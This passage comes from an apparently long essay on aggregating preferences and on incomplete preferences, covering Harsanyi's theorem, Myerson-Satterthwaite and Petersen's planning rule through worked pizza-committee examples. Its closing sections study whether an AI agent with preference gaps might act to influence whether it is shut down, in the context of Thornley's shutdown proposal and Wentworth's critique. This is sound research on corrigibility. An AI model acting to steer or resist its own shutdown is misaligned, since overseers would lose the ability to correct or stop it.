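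Geanakoplos and colleagues describe the same contrast for economies with several goods in *Generic inefficiency of stock market equilibrium*. Complete markets equalize people's rates of exchange, but incomplete markets generally don't. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi used this property of complete markets to construct a representative agent whose utility is a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. The farmers would get equal weights because they are equally rich. A richer farmer would get a larger weight, so the representative agent depends on the initial distribution of wealth. Later luck can change the weights in an incomplete market, but not in a complete one, because there the traders settle in advance who will get what in each circumstance.

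Wentworth and Lorell give their post an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Most economists say real markets have no representative agent, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that if the traders could all gain from contracts that would create one, someone could make money by arranging those contracts and taking a share.

Much of the economic evidence on existing markets supports the sceptics. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) models an economy with incomplete capital markets in which people can't finely adjust how much they work. A single household could reproduce that economy's overall behaviour only if the household's utility function was unstable or made it seek risk. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) argues that treating a varied group of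 utility maximisers as one is unjustified and usually misleading. Incomplete markets can still have a representative agent under some conditions. Jarrow and Larsson (2018) study these conditions for markets with trading restrictions and traders who disagree.

In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv apply a stricter test, requiring the representative to have the same kind of preferences as the people it represents. If those people differ only in their patience, for example, their representative must have some intermediate level of patience. Jackson and Yariv show that, even in complete markets, such a representative exists only under severe restrictions, including that each person's utility is linear in what they receive. Negishi's weighted sum and the ranking that David and John agree on don't have to meet this test, so a committee can act on one utility function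 that is unlike any of its members'.

### When private information prevents a deal

One answer to the challenge is that the members may not know what the others want. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, if it must also meet three conditions:

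- neither person can gain by misreporting their value
- neither expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside provides a subsidy

The theorem applies when the buyer's and seller's possible values cover overlapping ranges without gaps. The seller has a reason to ask for more than the item is worth to them, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. Sometimes they exaggerate so much that they miss a deal that would benefit both.

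Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Even the best procedure then produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one such procedure, each person names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 0.4 will ask for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 will offer about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. The missed deals are the least valuable ones, and the procedure still captures 27/32 of the possible gains. Capturing the rest would require an outsider to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the average value of all the possible gains.

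The members of a committee may not agree to act on one utility function even if they could gain by doing so. Wentworth and Lorell allow for a breakdown in bargaining but treat it as the exception. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that some breakdowns are unavoidable even when both sides are rational and contracts cost nothing to write.

David and John don't trade for money, though, and Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study a case closer to theirs. Two partners rank an Italian, an English and a Chinese restaurant in opposite orders, with the English one in the middle. Each partner's utility is 1 for their favourite and 0 for their least favourite, and only they know their utility for the middle one. If the partners count equally, they should compromise whenever their utilities for the English restaurant add up to more than 1. Each is tempted to understate how much they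 like the English restaurant. They can't pay each other, but a partner can accept a lower chance of their favourite in return for a higher chance of the compromise, much as David and John trade chances of giving way. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule that gives both partners reason to be honest always picks the best restaurant. In their calculations, however, the best available rule loses surprisingly little utility.

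The impossibility also has exceptions when money is available. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. At a fixed price of 2, they trade in the one case where both can gain. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the theorem depends on the assumption that the value of a dollar to each person never changes. Two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

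When there is more than one thing to trade, who owns what at the start also matters. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, analyse two people bargaining over two different assets. If each owns one, full efficiency is possible when the assets are worth more together than apart, but impossible when they are substitutes. If one person owns both, the reverse is true. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, find that the loss from private information shrinks as more traders join a market, so a large market should capture a larger share of the possible gains from trade than a committee of two.

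All these models assume that members can misreport their utilities. Software members might be able to show each other their code, or sign contracts that reveal private information only if the other side does the same. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post raised this possibility but expected such contracts to take a lot of resources. If so, the members would leave a gap open whenever closing it took more resources than it was worth.

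## What does Harsanyi's theorem imply when the members share the same beliefs?

David and John's contract gives them a ranking of pizzas, but it doesn't tell them how to choose between gambles. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out what form a group's preferences between gambles must take, provided that the group has complete ones. The theorem has three conditions:

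- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy them.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Take any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ that represent the members' preferences and any function U that represents the group's. If the conditions hold, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that

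U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

The constant doesn't affect any choice. The theorem assumes that everyone evaluates the same lotteries, so the members must agree on the probabilities. If they don't, the theorem generally fails.

### Two proofs

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 to Ann and a strawberry is worth 0.75 to Bob. We set the group's utility at 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. Suppose it is 0.6 when Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and 0.4 when Ann gets the coconut and Bob gets the banana. We want to find x, the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

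1. Compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the joint lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the split lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Either way, Ann has a 1/2 chance of an apple and Bob has a 1/2 chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group is too.
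3. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 1/2 chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, the group must also be indifferent. It therefore values an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, it values a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann at 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.
4. The joint lottery is worth x/2 to the group, and the split lottery is worth (0.3 + 0.3)/2. So x = 0.6, which is the sum of Ann's 0.5 and Bob's 0.75 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

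This proof assumes that the group can give Ann and Bob any combination of fruit. Harsanyi's own proof also relied on this assumption, which he didn't state until 1992. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call his first proof faulty and offer a general one. The theorem is true without the assumption, which matters for David and John because they have to share a pizza.

We can show the general argument by plotting each lottery over pizzas as a point on a sheet of paper, with David's expected utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical axis. If two lotteries share a point, both men are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the point. A coin toss between two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and the group's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The same holds in proportion for other probabilities,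 so the group's utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If we draw that utility as a height above the paper, the heights form a tilted plane with the equation U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c.

Three points that are not in a line determine a flat surface. In David and John's table, cheese is at (0, 0), anchovy at (3, 1) and mushroom at (1, 2). If the group's utilities for these are 0, 5 and 5, then 3w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so David's weight is 1 and John's is 2. The group must then value pepperoni at 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 and sausage at 4 + 2 × 4 = 12.

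We can check the last number directly. Both men expect 5/3 from a lottery with a 1/3 chance of anchovy and a 2/3 chance of mushroom, and also from a lottery with a 5/12 chance of sausage and a 7/12 chance of cheese. The first lottery is worth 5 to the group, so the second must be worth 5 as well, which makes sausage worth 12.

### Which way the weights point

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. With a weight of 1 for David and −1 for John, the group would be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, although both men prefer pepperoni. It would also be indifferent between sausage, which both like best, and cheese, which both like least.

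A stronger condition excludes such groups. It requires the group to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does. The weights can then always be non-negative. For example, suppose David expects a utility of 2 from both pepperoni and a coin toss between sausage and cheese, while John expects 3 from pepperoni and 2 from the toss. If John's weight were negative, the group would prefer the toss, which would violate the condition. If the group must also strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

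All these versions assume that the group has complete preferences. The veto committee satisfies every other condition, since its preferences are transitive, continuous and consistent with independence, and it never goes against a unanimous ranking. Harsanyi's theorem therefore shows what form the committee's utility function would take if it had one, but not that the committee must acquire one. Some critics also reject the independence axiom for groups, because it rules out valuing a fair lottery for its own sake.

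### What efficiency alone implies

Another result is often named after Harsanyi, and Critch and Russell (2017) attribute it to him in *Servant of Many Masters*, which studies agents that serve several principals. If members maximise expected utility and the group can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. This result doesn't assume that the group itself has preferences.

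To prove this for two members, we can plot each policy's expected utilities on a graph, as before. The group can reach any point on the straight line between two policies' points by randomising between the policies, so the available points form a convex set, a shape with no dents or holes.

Let P be the point for a Pareto-optimal policy. No available point lies in the quarter of the plane above and to the right of P, since it would be better for both members. That quarter is also convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The line must pass through P. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quarter, so it slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical. Such a line has an equation w₁x + w₂y = k in which neither weight is negative. Every available point lies on the line or on the side away from the quarter, where w₁x + w₂y is at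 most k. Since P lies on the line, it maximises the weighted sum. With three members, a plane replaces the line.

If the members share the same beliefs, an agent that follows a Pareto-optimal policy acts like an expected utility maximiser with the utility function w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

For example, the table gives the weighted sum for each of David and John's four plans, where John's weight is 1 minus David's.

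| Plan | David's weight 1/4 | David's weight 1/2 | David's weight 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Accept both | 2.125 | 2.25 | 2.375 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.25 | 2 | 1.75 |

Accepting both offers is best if David's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Accepting only anchovy is best above that range, and accepting only pepperoni is best below it. No weights make it best to refuse both offers, but the two men together refuse both if each keeps his veto.

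When David's weight is exactly 2/3, accepting both offers ties with accepting only anchovy, and with every random mixture of the two. All these options are Pareto-optimal, but they divide the gains differently, so the weights alone don't determine which one the committee should choose.

When a weight is zero, a policy that is not Pareto-optimal can tie for the highest weighted sum. Suppose two policies each give David 3, but one gives John 1 and the other gives him 0. If John's weight is zero, both policies maximise the weighted sum, although the one that gives him 0 is not Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell overlook this case when they state that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The "if" part holds when every weight is positive, because any change that helped one member and hurt nobody would raise the sum.

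We can't always avoid zero weights. If the available points fill a circle, the point furthest to the right is Pareto-optimal, but the tangent there is vertical, so the second member gets no weight. If the group can choose only from finitely many policies and their mixtures, the shape has straight edges, and each Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of positive weights.

This result concerns one choice from one set of policies, so a committee could be efficient in each of two problems while using different weights. Suppose David and John face the same four plans on two evenings, and their utilities add up across evenings. If they accept only anchovy on the first evening and only pepperoni on the second, David expects 4.5 in total and John expects 3.5. If they accepted both offers on both evenings, they would expect 5 and 4. To be efficient over the two evenings together, they need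 to choose plans that are both best under the same weights.

The forum post *A fungibility theorem* uses efficiency to argue that a person with several values should maximise a weighted combination of them. Its author thinks this gives people a reason to act as maximisers, whereas the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem only describes those who already obey its axioms. Efficiency is a weaker assumption than completeness, but it doesn't determine which of the efficient policies the committee should choose, and the committee may have no preference between them.

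### Dropping completeness

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, let both the members and the group have preferential gaps. Each member, and the group, then has a set of utility functions that works like a veto committee. If the group follows every unanimous ranking by its members, then under a technical condition every utility function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with non-negative weights, plus possibly a constant.

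If each member has a single utility function, the gaps in the group's preferences come entirely from its allowing more than one set of weights. The veto committee is the extreme case, since it allows all non-negative weights. Suppose David and John instead agree that David's weight should be somewhere between 1/2 and 3/4. Anchovy beats mushroom whenever David's weight is above 1/3, so they will swap mushroom for anchovy. Pepperoni beats anchovy only if his weight is below 2/3, so they still have a gap between those two. They had these same preferences under their contract when David's waiver didn't hold. A committee can therefore fall between vetoes and a single utility function without breaking any of Harsanyi's other conditions.

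The group can also have fewer gaps than its members. If David can't decide whether anchovy is worth 1.5 or 3 to him, he has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni, which is worth 2 to him. The group could treat anchovy as worth 3 to him, choose one set of weights and have complete preferences. In other cases, the weights the group can use depend on which utility functions it uses. Danan and colleagues describe a group that gives its second member a weight of 1/4 under one of that member's utility functions and 3/4 under another, but doesn't allow those weights to be swapped.

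Pareto indifference is a much weaker requirement when members have incomplete preferences, because such a member is indifferent between two lotteries only when all of that member's utility functions give them the same value. In one of the paper's examples, the two members are never both indifferent between two different lotteries, so Pareto indifference places no limits on the group. In general, the condition allows a group to count a member twice, with a positive weight on one of the member's utility functions and a negative weight on another.

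### Building a group from pairs

Members may find it easier to agree in pairs than all at once. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) study groups in which every coalition of members has its own preferences, which may be incomplete. They assume the Extended Pareto Rule: if two coalitions with no members in common both prefer X to Y, so does the coalition that combines them.

Suppose a committee has three members. The first two have agreed to maximise u₁ + 2u₂, and the second and third have agreed to maximise u₂ + 3u₃. The rule then determines the whole committee's preferences.

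1. If we divide the committee into the first pair and the third member, any utility function in the committee's set must have the form t(u₁ + 2u₂) + su₃.
2. If we divide it into the first member and the other pair, the same function must have the form ru₁ + q(u₂ + 3u₃).
3. Matching the terms gives r = t, q = 2t and s = 3q = 6t.
4. The committee's only utility function, apart from changes of scale, is therefore u₁ + 2u₂ + 6u₃.

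If the first and third members also reach an agreement, they must use weights in the ratio 1 to 6. Baucells and Shapley compare this to the absence of arbitrage in a market, where the exchange rate between two currencies must match the rate through a third. Step 3 works only if no member's utility function is a combination of the other two plus a constant.

The same reasoning applies to larger committees if the agreements link all the members in one network. A committee of ten has 45 possible pairs, but nine agreements are enough to link everyone. Baucells and Sarin (2002) find in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria* that, under some conditions, two members need to agree on only one feature of the options. One comparison can be enough because it fixes the exchange rate between their utilities.

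Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, extend the result from pairs to overlapping coalitions of any size. They assume that, for each member, there are two options between which only that member has a preference. Without this assumption, the result can fail. In their counterexample with four members, the coalition of the first two and the coalition of the last three both have complete preferences, but the whole group's preferences are incomplete.

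These results help explain how a large committee could come to act on one utility function, but they don't show that it must. Each pair first has to agree on its own exchange rate, and the theorems don't give it a reason to. If David and John are the only members, the results don't resolve any of their disagreement.

### Setting the weights

Because utilities have no common unit, we can make every weight equal to 1 by rescaling the members' utilities. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal treatment.

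If the group sets each member's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and then adds the results, its preference between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. David's and John's utilities both run from 0 to 4, so anchovy scores 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 and mushroom scores 1/4 + 2/4 = 0.75. Suppose the menu gains an olive pizza, which David values at −6 and John considers no worse than cheese. David's utilities now cover a range of 10, so anchovy scores 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and mushroom scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The group now prefers mushroom to anchovy, even though neither man would order the olive pizza.

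Harsanyi accepted that people may lack the facts to compare utilities objectively. But he argued that someone whose moral judgements satisfy his conditions must still act as if they had made the comparison, just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events. An observer can therefore infer the weights from a group's complete preferences, but a committee still forming its preferences can't choose its weights this way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a principle of impartiality would help the committee choose. If people's levels of well-being are comparable, and it makes no moral difference who has which level, the group must use the same utility scale for everyone.

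The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights may vary with the members' utilities. If John comes to like anchovy, his utility for it rises, but the theorem also allows the group to change his weight. Sen wanted a theorem in which the weights stay fixed whatever the members want. Mongin (1994) worked on this problem, and Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, credit him with versions of the theorem that keep the weights fixed.

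Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how someone ranks lotteries, and needn't be proportional to that person's well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their utilities add up to about 3.16. A group that adds utilities prefers the equal outcome, while a utilitarian would be indifferent because total well-being is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report that Sen therefore considered the theorem "primarily a representation theorem".

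Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that this objection is largely about the meaning of "well-being". Before decision theory, she suggests, the term wasn't precise enough to settle whether one improvement was, say, exactly twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to settle it by using people's attitudes to risk. She accepts that this still yields only a weighted sum, since it provides no way to compare one person's gains with another's. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but criticises the defence of Harsanyi that appeals to it.

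Even without a settled measure of well-being, the theorem links a group's attitude to inequality to its members' attitudes to risk. In the square-root example, each person would rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the group would rather give two people 5 units each than give one of them all 10. A committee can maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities whatever those utilities measure. But judging whether the weights are fair requires comparing how much the members stand to gain, and their choices between lotteries don't provide that comparison.

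## Does an agent that plans ahead end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets an agent with preferential gaps avoid dominated results by planning ahead. Under the rule, the options an agent once had limit what it may choose later, and each limit settles a choice that its preferences had left open. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this gradual filling of gaps trammelling. The paper's trammelling concern is that, over enough choices, the limits might add up until the agent behaves just like an expected utility maximiser.

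The concern grew out of Soares's argument about contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* predicts from that argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. Trammelling would have the same effect through the agent's planning alone, without any contract between members.

### A loss spread over two problems

Suppose a committee has two members and three options, A, A+ and B, whose payoffs to the two members are (4, 1), (4.5, 1.5) and (1, 4) respectively. The committee prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of the others. It must choose first between A and B, and then between A+ and B. Each member's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two choices.

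| First choice | Second choice | Total | First member's weight for which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (8.5, 2.5) | 1/2 or more |
| A | B | (5, 5) | None |
| B | A+ | (5.5, 5.5) | 5/12 to 1/2 |
| B | B | (2, 8) | 5/12 or less |

A committee that takes A and then B leaves each member half a unit worse off than if it had taken B and then A+. Neither choice looks like a mistake by itself, because the committee has a gap in both problems. But no single weighting of the members fits both choices. If the first member's weight is w and the second's is 1 − w, A is worth 1 + 3w, B is worth 4 − 3w and A+ is worth 1.5 + 3w. Taking A over B requires w to be at least 1/2, while taking B over A+ requires it to be at most 5/12.

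The same result holds if only one of the problems will arise and each is equally likely. Halving each total in the table then gives the expected utility. A committee that would take A in the first case and B in the second is still worse off than one that would take B in the first and A+ in the second.

The committee has less freedom when it foresees more choices. Suppose it foresees a hundred choices between B and some version of A, and each version adds a different amount s, which may be negative, to both members' payoffs. If the committee takes one version of A and passes up another with a higher s, reversing those two choices would raise both members' totals by the difference in s. An undominated plan must therefore choose A above some cutoff value of s and B below it, as an agent with one utility function would. If the cutoff is at s = 0.3, for example, the committee acts as if it gives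 its first member a weight of 0.45.

### Foreseen and unforeseen problems

How closely a committee that plans ahead resembles an agent with complete preferences depends on what it knows when it starts. If it foresees every choice, it can cover them all in one plan. If it can also randomise between plans, the supporting-line argument from Harsanyi's setting applies, and any efficient plan maximises a single weighted sum of the members' utilities. Once it adopts such a plan, the committee behaves as if it had a single utility function. This holds even if the committee is uncertain which problems will arise, as long as it can list the possibilities and give them probabilities, because a plan can specify what to do in each case.

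Whether the committee can randomise affects whether it will choose C. If its only options are A, B and C = (2, 2), neither A nor B is better than C for both members, so a committee that can't toss coins may take C. But no weights make C the best option, because C is always worth 2 and either A or B is always worth at least 2.5. If the committee can toss a coin between A and B, both members expect 2.5 from the toss, so it won't take C.

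Suppose the committee thinks the first problem is the only one. It takes A, then is unexpectedly offered A+ or B. Its possible totals are now (8.5, 2.5) and (5, 5). It has a gap between them, so it may take B, even though B followed by A+ would have given it (5.5, 5.5). This is not a dominated strategy in the sense the coherence argument needs, because the committee didn't know about the better course while it could still take it. Its two choices fit different weights, but neither was a mistake.

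Still, an agent with fixed positive weights would have avoided the loss without any foresight. If an agent maximises the same weighted sum in every problem, and its choices don't affect which problems come later, it also maximises the weighted sum of the members' totals, so no other series of choices could have been better for both members. A committee that expects surprises therefore has some reason to fix its weights in advance.

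The agent could also fix the weights as it goes. After taking A over B, it could treat the first member's weight as at least 1/2 from then on, which would commit it to taking A+ over B. Each choice would narrow the range of weights left for the next one. This is the most gradual form of trammelling, and the second member has a good reason to resist it, because that member gets 5 from the wasteful total of (5, 5) but only 2.5 from the efficient total of (8.5, 2.5).

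Unforeseen problems may be the more realistic case. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, studies decision trees that grow in ways nobody can fully model in advance, and regards this as a more severe limitation than having a wrong model or overlooking some contingencies. An agent with gaps in its preferences may also need less foresight than these examples suggest. Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, applies his theory of choice with several priors to decisions over time. He finds that an agent can sometimes reach an undominated plan through a finite calculation in each period, ignoring distant future states and perhaps unlikely contingencies. Such an agent would behave much like a satisficer, who looks for a good enough option rather than the best one.

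### What the agent may choose and what it does choose

Petersen's reply to the trammelling concern starts from Richard Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent actually chooses. At the start of the two-problem example, the committee's preferences permit three plans and require none. If the committee settles on B followed by A+, its behaviour fits a weight between 5/12 and 1/2, but the other two plans were just as acceptable when it chose.

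Petersen and Eric Chen illustrate this part of the argument with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The hay and the water are each five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. This doesn't show that the mule prefers hay to water, because the prediction is based on the direction it happened to pick.

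Petersen and Chen treat the mule's next decision as a continuation of the same tree, in reply to a critic who might say that it would reveal a preference. If the mule foresaw the decision, or gave it some probability, its plan already covered what to do. The plan may lead the mule to turn down something it would have accepted in other circumstances, but only because it had a better option when it made the plan. This is why the committee that has taken A must take A+ over B. The total of (5, 5) was unacceptable from the start, so the restriction was part of the first choice of plan and didn't build up over later choices.

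This reply shows that the committee's cutoff in the hundred-choice example could have been somewhere else. But anyone who learns the cutoff can still predict every choice the committee will make, as they could for an agent with a utility function.

### What happens when new options appear

The distinction helps less when the agent couldn't have considered a later choice, because it had no view on whether that choice was acceptable. Petersen proves several results for these cases in trees without chance events.

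If the tree turns out to have more branches than the agent thought, but they lead only to outcomes it already knew about, the gaps in its preferences stay the same. Suppose the committee sees a choice between A and B, heads for B, and then finds a second choice between A and B. It may still choose either one, because the acceptable outcomes haven't changed. The rule limits which outcomes the agent may end up with, but not how it gets to them.

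Learning about new outcomes can make an agent act as if its preferences were more complete. Suppose the committee gives up A for B, and only then learns that it could swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Petersen extends the rule so that an agent never picks an option worse than one it knowingly turned down. Because the committee turned down A, it must now keep B, as if it preferred B to A−, even though it has a preferential gap between them. No earlier plan covered this choice.

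Petersen shows a limit to how far planning can make an agent act as if its preferences were complete. He sorts the options into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare two options only if they are in the same class. One class might contain A−, A and A+, and another B−, B and B+. The best option in each class always remains open, because the agent can never have turned down anything better. So however the decision tree grows, the agent may choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. In this example A+ and B+ stay open, even if the agent's earlier choices have settled the choice between B and A−. Petersen also describes options as pairs of values, where the agent can compare two pairs only if their first values match, and then prefers the one with the higher second value. The options that stay open are those with the highest second value for each first value.

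The bound fits some kinds of agent better than others. Options can be sorted into classes only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Comparability usually isn't transitive for a committee with vetoes. For example, taking 4 units from each member turns A into (0, −3), which both members like less than B. The committee can compare this outcome with A and with B, but it can't compare A with B, so large enough fees link the two classes.

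Another of Petersen's results assumes only that preferences are transitive, so it does cover such committees. If an agent can't compare any of a set of options with each other, and no other option is better than any of them, the agent remains free to choose between them. But a committee may not have two options that meet this condition. David and John both like sausage pizza best, so no two of their pizzas meet it. If payoffs add up over an endless series of problems, some later total can be better than any earlier one, so no options meet it.

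The gaps may stay open even though nothing guarantees that they will. If nobody ever offers David and John a sausage pizza, they can't have turned one down, so sausage won't restrict their choice between anchovy and pepperoni. How much freedom an agent keeps depends on what it has been offered, so Petersen argues that anyone worried about completion needs to consider the particular preferences and decision trees involved.

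Petersen notes that the argument about foreseen choices is conceptual and not a theorem, although the results about new options could reassure readers who reject it. Petersen also notes that the analysis omits trees with both unforeseen branches and chance events, and that it gives no full account of how to choose when the tree may grow. The existing literature has no such account either, even for agents with complete preferences.

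### Wentworth's response

Wentworth replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Petersen had defined trammelling wrongly. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one of several permitted plans at the start, and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On his reading, the rule therefore moves the completion to the start rather than preventing it. Nobody knows in advance which complete preferences the agent will act on, but Wentworth didn't see why that should matter.

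He was thinking of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown, which requires a gap between outcomes that differ in when the system shuts down. Wentworth feared that an agent with Petersen's rule would choose at the start between a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button and one in which nobody does, and would then work to carry out the chosen plan. For this purpose he cared about what the agent would actually do rather than what it might have done.

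Petersen answered with the example of a single choice among A, A+ and B. The agent won't take A, because A+ is better. If it takes B, an observer can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if offered the same options again. The observer also can't conclude that it is indifferent between the two, because it might still take A+ if the options also included B+, a sweetened version of B. Choosing a whole plan at the start is the same kind of choice. Petersen concluded that picking one plan doesn't shrink the set of plans the agent finds acceptable.

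This matters for Thornley's proposal because an agent that finds several outcomes acceptable doesn't mind moving probability from one to another, so it has no reason to give anything up to do it. Petersen agreed that this alone would not keep an agent from interfering with the button, and pointed out that the proposal adds further requirements.

Wentworth then restated the question in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. A suitable agent would not spend resources to move between outcomes where someone presses the button and outcomes where nobody does, but would spend them on improvements within each group. He asked whether an agent that plans would still behave this way. Petersen had not yet worked out how the rule works when combined with the rest of Thornley's requirements and couldn't give a definite answer, but thought the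 results about new options were grounds for optimism.

Another commenter tried to illustrate the problem with a version of the single-sweetening pump. An agent that starts with A and foresees offers of B and then A+ must take B first, even though it has a gap between A and B. The commenter saw this as the agent acting across a gap for its own benefit, as negotiating members would. Petersen replied that the agent may end up with B or A+ and has no reason to favour either. Both descriptions are correct. The example shows that an agent with gaps will sometimes move from one kind of outcome to another on purpose. But taking B doesn't reveal a preference for B over A, because the first choice is between A and an opportunity that includes A+.

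Most of the disagreement comes from the two sides answering different questions. Wentworth correctly describes what an observer could predict after the agent has chosen a plan that covers everything, and Petersen correctly describes what the agent would have accepted before that. An observer who could restart the agent many times might see it follow a different plan each time, but might never find evidence of a gap in its preferences by watching a single run. Wentworth's question is more useful for forecasting the behavior of one long-lived system that has already made its plans.

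Petersen's answer also has a weak point if the agent picks its plan at random. Suppose the committee in the two-problem example gives each of its three acceptable plans a probability of 1/3. Each member then expects a total of (8.5 + 5.5 + 2)/3 ≈ 5.33, but both would get 5.5 if the committee took B and then A+. If the committee can compare ways of picking a plan, it will prefer taking B and then A+ to the random draw. It could still toss a coin between A followed by A+ and B followed by A+, since these tie when the first member's weight is 1/2, but an expected utility maximiser with that weight could do the same. The committee can keep all three plans open only if it leaves the way it picks among them out of its planning.

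### Does every agent with gaps have a simpler counterpart?

One commenter asked Petersen why designers should bother with preference gaps if they can always describe the agent's behaviour afterwards as that of an agent with complete preferences, and could build that agent instead. A participant in *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems* (2023), an online dialogue with comments, claimed more generally that for any interesting and capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could construct a similarly powerful agent with complete ones, often trivially, and that the second agent would often be simpler and more natural.

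Another participant called Petersen's results a counterexample, since they weaken the axioms of expected utility theory enough to allow an agent that people can shut down. The first participant saw no contradiction, arguing that anyone who can build an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality can build one with complete preferences at least as easily, and that the latter won't need any such rule. The reply is sound on this narrow point. Petersen shows that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated results, but that ability doesn't make them harder to replace.

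For the committee, the construction is short. We can give the first member a weight of 0.45 and maximise the weighted sum in every problem. The new agent takes B and then A+, needs no record of what it has turned down, and never ends up with a dominated total in problems of this kind. But any other positive weights would also work, and the committee's preferences don't favour one set over another. The construction shows that such an agent exists, but it gives the original agent no reason to become one. Claiming that the new agent is simpler would also require a measure of simplicity, which the dialogue doesn't include.

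The participants also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The one who made the claim thought that anyone proposing to make a powerful system safe by giving it incomplete preferences must show that the result is safe. For this participant, it was enough to accept that powerful artificial minds are possible and could have almost any goal. Others objected that showing something is possible doesn't show it is likely, and that calling a system "powerful" might already involve assuming that its preferences are complete.

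The counterpart also behaves differently when a swap requires giving something up. With a weight of 0.45, A is worth 2.35 and B is worth 2.65, so the counterpart will give up almost 0.3 units from each member to exchange A for B. The original committee doesn't prefer B to A and has no reason to give up anything. This difference doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to avoid dominated results, but it does matter to one who wants a system that won't sacrifice anything to influence whether someone shuts it down. The participant who made the claim accepted that Petersen's construction looked promising for preferences of that unusual kind.

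## Can a committee insist on a fair lottery without becoming exploitable?

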